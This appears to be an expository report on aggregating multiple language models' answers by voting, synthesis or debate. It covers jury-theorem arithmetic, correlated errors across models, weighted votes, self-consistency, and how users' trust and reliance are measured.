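# Combining several language models' answers by vote, synthesis or debate, and the effect on users' trust

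## From several answers to one: the choices and the terms

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. Some systems use this variation: they put one question to several models, or several times to one model, and combine the answers into one. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods under the name "LLM ensemble", after the older machine-learning practice of pooling several predictors.

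Researchers who study these systems ask how often the combined answer is right and how much people believe and follow it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

In this report, an adviser is any single source of an answer, whether a model, one of several samples from the same model, or an agent (a model with its own instructions and often its own tools). A panel is the group of advisers that answer the same question, and aggregation is any procedure that turns their answers into one output.

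### Why one question gets several answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

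pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "no" has 0.4, about two runs in five will start with "no", and the rest of the answer in those runs will depend on that word.

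At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds the caution "at least theoretically", because the tokens' scores can change between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) traces this second, unintended kind of randomness to the way companies run their models. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, the other requests in the batch affect the arithmetic, and two successive requests may go to different chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain.

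Users cannot always turn off a model's randomness. GPT-5, for example, does not let them set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same task of writing test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. A steady average is therefore more reassuring to a developer who runs thousands of queries than to a person who asks one question.

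Different models differ for more lasting reasons. Chen and colleagues list architecture, size, training data and training method among them. Instructions matter too, since an agent told to look for risks may weigh the same facts differently from one told to be brief. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite many earlier studies in which models changed their answer when a user challenged it, rephrased the question slightly or asked again. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even when a user repeats a request exactly, the surrounding software may retrieve different documents or load different memories, so the model may not receive the same input.

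In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) draw on research on human advice for two reasons to collect several answers instead of asking the best model once. Independent errors tend to offset one another when someone combines the opinions, and advisers who draw on different information can correct one another's biases. Both reasons depend on the advisers making different mistakes. Sampling one model five times can reduce the effect of chance, but if the model never learned a fact, none of the five answers is likely to contain it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that, in ensembles generally, a few models that err differently tend to help more than many similar ones, the gain can fade beyond a certain number, and every extra answer takes more computing time.

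### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a panel of five advisers whether it is safe to take two drugs together. The correct answer is no. Three advisers answer yes and two answer no, and one of the two who answer no names a documented interaction between the drugs.

Three of the five answers give the same wrong result, and only one of the five contains the most useful piece of information. Whether the user sees that information depends on how the system turns the five answers into one.

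### Four things to do with the answers

The simplest procedure is a majority vote, in which a program returns the answer that the most advisers gave, even if they are less than half of the panel. The best-known version, self-consistency, samples one model repeatedly and keeps the most common final answer. Voting needs no further model, but the program must be able to tell which answers match. This is easy when each answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test and much harder when each is a page of advice. Voting also ignores the reasons for an answer, so one backed by evidence counts the same as a guess.

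In a synthesis, another model, called the meta-agent, reads all the panel's answers and writes a new text (in some systems it only picks a winner). It can work with answers of any form, and it can include a good reason from one adviser in the final text. But the meta-agent is also a language model, so its output is as subject to chance and error as the advisers' answers. It may also make an error specific to its role, called fabricated consensus, in which it reports an agreement that the advisers' answers do not contain. A user who sees only the synthesis cannot tell that this has happened.

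In multi-agent debate, each adviser reads the others' answers and may revise its own, over several rounds. Researchers disagree about how the debate should end. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, quotes one founding paper in which the models work towards a common final answer, another that does not require consensus, and a third in which a judge manages the exchange and obtains the solution. The review counts an exchange as debate only if two or more agents discuss the same task and can put opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and a single model reflecting on its own work. Most designs in the review choose the final answer by vote, so debate often comes before voting rather than replacing it. If the advisers end in agreement, the result is a post-debate consensus. It differs from five separate answers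 that happen to coincide, because the advisers have read one another's answers.

The last option is to show the user every answer, as some commercial products that query several models do. This preserves all the answers, including dissenting ones, but the user has to read them all and decide which to believe. People may not be especially good at this. In the earlier research that Tsuchiya and Baba summarise, people preferred to choose among opinions themselves but rarely did better than a simple average.

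### Reliability, trust and reliance

Actual reliability is how often the output is correct. Researchers can measure it without users, using questions with known answers. Perceived reliability is how often users think the output is correct, so researchers have to ask them.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge whether a model's answer is right. The 301 participants read a question with a model's answer or explanation and estimated the probability that the model was right. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, answered between 50% and 63% of the deliberately hard questions correctly. When participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default, they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did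 not improve accuracy. Newer models have long since overtaken these three, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But people probably still judge answers by their prose, which is a reason for care with any procedure that produces longer and smoother text.

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that they can depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires in which users rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that the advice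 is the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject one recommendation.

People's stated trust in an AI is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following. Researchers can learn something from such a questionnaire, but it is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

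Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the output is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure these behaviors and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A user can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

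### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Simpler behavioural measures have a similar weakness. The agreement fraction is the share of a user's final answers that match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. A user who always follows the AI scores 100% on both, however bad its advice. The agreement fraction also counts cases in which the user would have given the same answer without the AI.

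Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the user answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22, use some such sequence. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the user and the AI agree at the start, because nobody can tell there whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. Four remain:

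| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, comes from the first two rows. It is the share of cases in which a user who first disagreed with a correct AI switches to its answer:

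RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + underreliance)

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, comes from the last two. It is the share of cases in which a user who first disagreed with a wrong AI keeps their own correct answer:

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and neither is very informative alone. A user who always follows the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who never follows it has the reverse. To score high on both, a user has to tell good advice from bad.

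Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong on half. Among those who saw only the advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, while their RSR, at 69.5%, was not significantly different. Average trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 in the first and 4.40 in the second, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect of the highlighting.

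This result is tentative because the difference in RAIR only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) and rests on few cases. First answers were right about 55% of the time, so if the mistakes were spread evenly, each participant received correct advice after a wrong first answer only three or four times. At a RAIR of 30%, participants changed their minds in those cases about once each, on average.

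A panel adds a further difficulty because its models can give different advice. Tsuchiya and Baba define reliance on a divided panel as following the majority. In the drug case, the three models in the majority wrongly answer yes. A user who first answered no raises RSR by keeping that answer and lowers it by switching to yes. Another user might first answer yes, then change to no after reading about the documented interaction. This is about the best outcome a panel can produce, since one model's evidence corrects a mistake that the user shared with most of the panel. Neither RAIR nor RSR records it, because the user initially agreed with the majority. Only the accuracy of the final answers reflects the correction, so an experiment with panels has to report that figure as well.

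## How many answers to collect, and what their agreement is worth

The usual argument for collecting several answers is Condorcet's jury theorem, an idea published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. In its simplest modern form, the theorem assumes that each adviser has the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that the advisers err independently, so one adviser's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the panel grows.

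If three advisers are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, for a total of 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.70 for a single adviser. The same calculation gives 0.837 for five advisers and 0.938 for thirteen.

Adding a fourth adviser to a panel of three does not make it more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. The extra vote can change the outcome only by turning a 2 to 1 vote into a tie, and the coin toss is then as likely to overturn a right majority as a wrong one. The assumption that p is above one half also matters. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, enlarging the panel from three to five lowers the probability of a right majority from 0.352 to 0.317.

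### What a margin is worth

The 0.837 figure for five advisers is an average over every way they might vote. Once they have voted, their margin gives a better estimate.

Suppose that a advisers chose the more popular answer and b chose the other, so the margin is d = a − b, and write q = 1 − p for the chance that one adviser is wrong. If the majority is right, a advisers were right and b were wrong, which has probability pᵃqᵇ times the number of ways to arrange the votes. If the majority is wrong, the probability is qᵃpᵇ times the same number. That number cancels, and the chance that the majority is right is

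pᵃqᵇ / (pᵃqᵇ + qᵃpᵇ) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵈ)

For five advisers with p = 0.7, this gives:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% |

The most common result is a 3 to 2 vote, and the majority's answer is then no more likely to be right than a single adviser's. The vote in the drug case was 3 to 2, so a user who knew only that each adviser was right 70% of the time should have had 70% confidence in the majority's answer.

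The formula does not include the size of the panel, so a vote of 8 to 6 justifies the same confidence as a vote of 2 to 0. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) work through this case in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. At p = 0.7, a panel of 14 is right with probability 0.938 on average, but after an 8 to 6 vote the probability that the majority is right is only 1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)²) = 0.845. Users are therefore right to trust the panel less after a narrow vote.

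The formula needs p for the specific question, but developers usually have only an average over many questions. Sasahara and colleagues show that this average can mislead. If p is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, average accuracy is still 70%, but a panel of 14 is right only 76% of the time, not the 94% the formula gives for p = 0.70. Applying the same arithmetic to each half shows that nearly all 8-to-6 votes come from the harder half, and that the majority in those votes is right about 52% of the time. Real questions also vary in difficulty, so a narrow vote probably deserves less confidence than the formula gives it at the average accuracy.

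### Larger panels disagree more often

Condorcet's theorem is about the majority's answer, but a user who sees every answer also sees how the panel divided. Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side, such as 3 to 2 but not 4 to 1. They chose this threshold because people may react differently to a lone dissenter than to a larger minority, and because one adviser's error cannot explain two dissenting votes.

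Visible dissent is absent only when the number of advisers who are right is zero, one, all but one, or all. Subtracting the probabilities of these outcomes from 1 gives, for a panel of K advisers (at least four),

P(visible dissent) = 1 − pᴷ⁻¹(p + Kq) − qᴷ⁻¹(q + Kp)

With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the first subtracted term is 0.9¹⁹ × 2.9, or about 0.39, and the second is negligible. There is therefore visible dissent about 61% of the time, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. On average, two of the 20 advisers are wrong, so a visible minority is normal.

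Swapping p and q does not change the formula's value. Advisers who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70% of the time, so a user cannot tell which kind of panel they have from how often it splits.

As a panel grows, visible dissent and a correct majority both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each adviser added to a large panel multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below 0.8, near-unanimity disappears faster than wrong majorities do, so visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that this first happens with 6 advisers at p = 0.6, with 14 at p = 0.7 and with 32 at p = 0.75. It never happens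 when p is 0.8 or higher.

These crossover sizes are easy to misread because a panel can be both divided and right. With 14 advisers at p = 0.7, 89% of panels are divided and right. The crossover occurs because panels that are divided and wrong (6.2%) have become more common than panels that are nearly unanimous and right (4.8%). It is not a reason to stop adding advisers, because adding more still makes the majority more reliable.

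Sasahara and colleagues propose using panels of the crossover sizes to test different ways of presenting a panel's answers. All of these figures come from a mathematical model, and the study contains no measurements of users. Its suggestion that people will rely less on a correct majority when they see more dissent is a hypothesis that only experiments with people can test.

### When advisers make the same mistakes

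The theorem's most doubtful assumption is independence. Suppose that on 20% of questions all the advisers give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same source. On the other 80% they err independently, and each is right 87.5% of the time. Each adviser's average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%, so testing the advisers one at a time would not reveal the problem. The majority's accuracy does reveal it:

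| Advisers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.0% |

When advisers share errors, a panel can be right at most 80% of the time, however large it is. A panel of five comes within about one percentage point of this limit.

Unanimity loses much more of its value. The five advisers are unanimously right on 0.8 × 0.875⁵ = 41% of all questions and unanimously wrong on 20%, so a unanimous answer is right about 67% of the time, against 98.6% if errors are independent. Users would also see unanimous answers more often, on 61% of questions instead of 17%.

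In this example, a 4 to 1 vote is right 99.7% of the time, more often than a unanimous one, because the dissenting vote shows that the question is not among those on which every adviser fails. Shared errors in real panels are less all-or-nothing, and in the measurements below unanimous panels are right more often than divided ones. But Sasahara and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar effect, the "paradox of unanimity", in which the possibility of a systematic failure makes overwhelming agreement less reassuring.

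Milder dependence has similar effects. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels in which a shared random factor partly determined whether each adviser was right. With 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. This rose to about one in 2,000 when the correlation between the advisers' underlying scores was 0.2, and to about one in 66 when it was 0.5. The share of questions on which advisers visibly disagreed fell from 95% to 82.5% and then to 63%.

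If a panel splits less often than the formula predicts for its accuracy, the advisers' errors may be correlated. This comparison has been suggested as a diagnostic, but easy questions and unequal advisers can also reduce splits, so a developer would have to allow for both first. Nobody has yet validated the method on real panels.

### How often models fail together

Two models can agree on most questions without being dependent, because good models should converge on the right answer. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that matching wrong answers are better evidence of dependence. A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so models are unlikely to repeatedly give the same one by coincidence.

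Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, from Stanford's HELM project, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the second, from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

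Models from the same company shared more errors in both collections, as did models with the same architecture in the Hugging Face data, where that information was available. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures, which is discouraging for anyone assembling a panel of the best available models. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the overlap, since strong models that all answer correctly will appear to share an error if the key is wrong.

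Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou therefore used a stricter one for 38 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often the two would choose the same wrong answer, then measured the pair's agreement beyond that level. The average excess was small but still positive, between about 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This correction helps explain why models agree, but it doesn't change a panel's accuracy, because a majority vote for a wrong option is an error whatever caused the agreement.

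To express the loss in votes, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

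effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of advisers and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two advisers, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine models and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Nine independent advisers with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy, even allowing for some questions being harder than others, but the real panel reached 72.0%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable than split ones, but far less reliable than Condorcet's theorem implies.

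The effective number of votes was low even when the answers were clearer. It was 2.67 on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with definite answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses. This suggests that the models' "errors" are not just reasonable disagreements with the annotators about pairs that have no definite answer. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

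The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it does not predict how accurate a panel will be, because an average over pairs of advisers does not capture how errors combine across the whole panel. In the example with shared errors on 20% of questions, the correlation between two advisers is 0.58, so the formula counts five advisers as 1.5 votes. Yet their majority is right 78.7% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three independent advisers.

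Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that advisers can look independent in pairs and still all fail together more often than independent advisers would. If three advisers are each wrong half the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, one in which all three are wrong and three in which only one is. Each adviser is still wrong half the time, and any two still look independent, but all three are wrong on one question in four.

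When every adviser is wrong, a vote cannot produce the right answer, and neither can any other procedure that returns one of the advisers' answers. The share of questions on which this happens therefore limits the accuracy of such procedures. A synthesis could in principle escape this limit, because the meta-agent writes a new answer. Chen measured the share for 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. With so few failures, the true share could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 8.1%.

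Multiple-choice tests may make panels look safer than they are, since most users do not give a chatbot a list of options. When Chen asked the models graduate-level science questions without answer options, all of the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions, as graded by five language models. Such joint failures looked much rarer on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, because with dozens of models and only a few options, one model may well pick the right letter by luck.

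*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes an older test in which all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or about 1.3%. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, so a user who asked any five of them would have received the same wrong answer five times. On six more, 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

### Choosing the panel's size and members

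The gains from adding advisers shrink quickly. In Kohli's data, panels of five had 1.96 effective votes on average, 90% of what all nine provided. Three or five advisers is a sensible default for a vote, and a developer who wants more should first test whether the extra ones help on questions with known answers.

The choice of advisers matters more than their number. The easiest way to fill a panel is to sample one model repeatedly. If the request stays the same, the samples are independent for any given question, but the model's chance of being right varies between questions. Suppose a model is right in 90% of its runs on three quarters of questions and in 10% of its runs on the rest. Its average accuracy is again 70%. A majority of five samples is right 74.6% of the time, and no number of samples can raise this above 75%, because on the remaining questions more samples make the majority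 more likely to be wrong.

Adding a different model can help if it does well on questions the first one usually gets wrong. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, tested this with numerical estimates. Three models estimated a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price from photographs, with 100 photographs for each task. On the two weight tasks, the researchers also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperatures. Taking the median of one temperature-zero answer from each model worked best overall, and on average this median was closer to the truth than 68% of the individual estimates. Varying the temperature brought no significant benefit and cost more.

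One of their examples shows why. Two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer than any single model's estimate. This benefit applies more to numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel, than to multiple-choice tests, where two wrong options do not combine into the right one. The models were also small or old, but Chen reached a similar result with newer ones. When the members were of similar quality, a mixed panel with weakly correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model.

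That condition is important because a mixed panel often includes models weaker than its best member. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70%, all independently. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the user would do better to ask the strong adviser alone. Correlated errors make this more likely, since the weaker advisers are then less likely to be right when the strong one is wrong.

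Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models and compared each panel's majority vote with its best member on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In every panel, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. Yet the vote was more accurate than the best member in only 10% of panels. This comparison favors the best member, because it was chosen on the same questions used to measure its accuracy. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote was more accurate in 18.7% of panels.

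Kohli found the same pattern with nine models. On the main task, the panel (72.0%) was level with the best model (71.8%), and on three further tasks the best model was ahead by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Giving the more accurate models more weight in the vote hardly helped. A panel can easily be better than its average member, so voting is still useful to someone who can't tell which model is best. But a developer with even a few hundred test questions can find a strong model, and a panel should then have to beat that model to justify its cost.

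The company that made a model is a poor guide to whether it will differ usefully from the others in a mixed panel. Kohli found that errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Anthropic and Google. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

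Diversity scores can also mislead, because models can appear diverse just by being inaccurate. One measure that Kim tested, the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the panel's average error rate. Choosing the panel with the highest score would therefore mean choosing weak models.

Differences in what the models write are not a much better guide. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and found that pairs of models whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many errors on the ten benchmarks as other pairs. A measure based on file compression did better. They compressed two models' answers together, as in a zip file, and recorded how much space this saved compared with compressing them separately. The saving is larger when the texts share more patterns. After correcting for simple differences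 in which characters the models used, pairs with fewer shared patterns also had fewer shared errors. The association was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning), but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Because the result concerns pairs of models, it does not yet show that panels chosen this way give better answers.

A more direct method is to count the questions that two models both get wrong, although this requires questions with known answers. Kim found that among panels with similar accuracy, those with more of these shared errors gained less from voting. But the count was only slightly better than chance at predicting which panels of three would beat their best member, so a developer still has to run the whole panel on test questions and compare it with the best single model.

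## Choosing an answer by vote

To take a vote, a program collects the models' responses, extracts the final answer from each, groups matching answers, counts the answers in each group and returns the most common one. Every step except the counting involves choices that can change the result.

### From text to votes

A model usually writes some reasoning before its answer, so the program has to find the answer in the text. It can ask the model to end with a fixed phrase and search for that phrase, but some responses don't follow the format. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) made five passes over each response and found an answer in 99.5% of one model's samples and 98.6% of another's. Bahuguna left the remaining samples out of the vote instead of counting them as wrong.

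The program then has to recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared mathematical answers as numbers and multiple-choice answers by letter. On a multiple-choice test with four options, one model appeared to give 20 different answers until Althoubi excluded the responses that matched none of the four.

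Finally, two answers may tie. Bahuguna chose the tied answer that came first alphabetically, and found that a random choice would have changed accuracy only in the third decimal place. Ties matter more in small panels. If four advisers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the alphabetical rule always returns "no", so it is safer to use an odd number of advisers or to tell the user about the tie.

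### Self-consistency, then and now

For language models, the method began with self-consistency, the repeated sampling of one model, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning each time, but the program counts only the final answers. If the N samples end in the answers y₁ to y_N, it returns the answer y with the largest value of

Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if sample i gave the answer y and 0 if it did not. This works well when different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones.

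Early gains from voting were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known example, in which Google's PaLM-540B answered school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with a vote over 40 of its answers.

Newer models make fewer mistakes for a vote to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on recent models accuracy soon stopped rising as the number of samples grew, and sometimes fell. Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight on 500 mathematics problems raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and by 3.5 points for four others. The vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models gained less because they were already right about 95% of the time.

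A vote can also lower accuracy if the samples are worse than the single answer they replace. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared one answer at temperature zero with a vote over three answers at temperature 0.7. On GSM8K problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 81.3% to 83.3% but lowered that of Ministral 3 8B from 90.7% to 74.7%. Some of Ministral's samples contained broken arithmetic or no extractable answer, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the temperature was too high for this model. The limit of 320 tokens per sample, a third of the single answer's limit, may also have cut some samples short. A developer should therefore compare a vote with the best single answer available, which may be the one at temperature zero.

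### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a question has three options, and a model chooses the right one 35% of the time, one wrong option 45% of the time and the other 20% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote over five samples is right 34% of the time, a vote over 40 about 24% and a vote over 100 about 13%. As the number of samples grows, each option's share of the votes gets closer to its probability, so the vote becomes more likely to pick the answer that the model gives most often.

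Voting can also help a model that is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a large enough vote.

Bahuguna measured how often voting backfires on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered every question 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a vote over all 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the vote helped on fewer questions but by larger amounts. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the losses. Both models were weak on this test, where guessing gives 25%, so voting probably backfires on fewer questions with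 stronger models.

Bahuguna tried using agreement among a model's samples to decide which questions to vote on. He drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise voted over 64. This took about two thirds as many samples as always drawing 64, and accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points, so the rule saved computing time but didn't identify the questions on which voting did harm. Agreement was a poor guide because the models often repeated their mistakes. Even on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

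When a model is wrong, reasoning appears to make it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, changing only whether their reasoning mode was on. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on the mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This makes a wrong majority more likely on questions the model finds difficult, but reasoning also left fewer of those. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting removed a similar share of errors with and without reasoning on the mathematics problems.

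### Giving better advisers more weight

A plain vote counts every adviser equally. If the advisers are different models and a developer knows how often each is right, a weighted vote can do better. On a question with two options, the best weight for an adviser who is right with probability p is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the advisers err independently, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the adviser is right. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the program can give each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), add up the weights on each side, and return the answer with the larger total.

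An adviser who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so two such advisers have a combined weight of 1.69. If the strong adviser answers no and the two weaker ones answer yes, the weighted vote is no, which is right in 62% of such cases.

In this panel of three, the weighted vote always follows the strong adviser, so the developer could get the same result by asking that adviser alone. Weaker advisers become useful when there are more of them, because four that are each right 70% of the time can overrule the strong one if they all disagree with it. The weighted vote of all five is then right 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a plain vote.

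Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call this method Optimal Weight and extend it to questions with K options:

w = ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

They prove that if the advisers' errors are independent, no other way of combining the answers is right more often than this weighted vote. The weights depend on the number of options. With four options, the weights in the example become 3.30 for the strong adviser and 1.95 for each weaker one, so two weaker advisers who agree outweigh the strong one. Two mistaken advisers would often choose different wrong options, so agreement between two advisers is better evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question. This reasoning is less convincing when one wrong option is especially tempting.

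The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which isn't true of real models. In Kohli's panel of nine models, giving the more accurate ones more weight hardly helped. When one model supplies all the samples, Optimal Weight gives the same result as a plain vote, because every sample is equally accurate and so gets the same weight.

For repeated samples, a developer could instead weight each answer by the model's confidence in it, such as the probability it gave the answer's tokens. Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight models and five sets of questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability was a sign of a right answer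 when reasoning was off, but of a wrong answer when reasoning was on. Talebirad and colleagues also found no significant benefit from weighting their models' numerical estimates by confidence.
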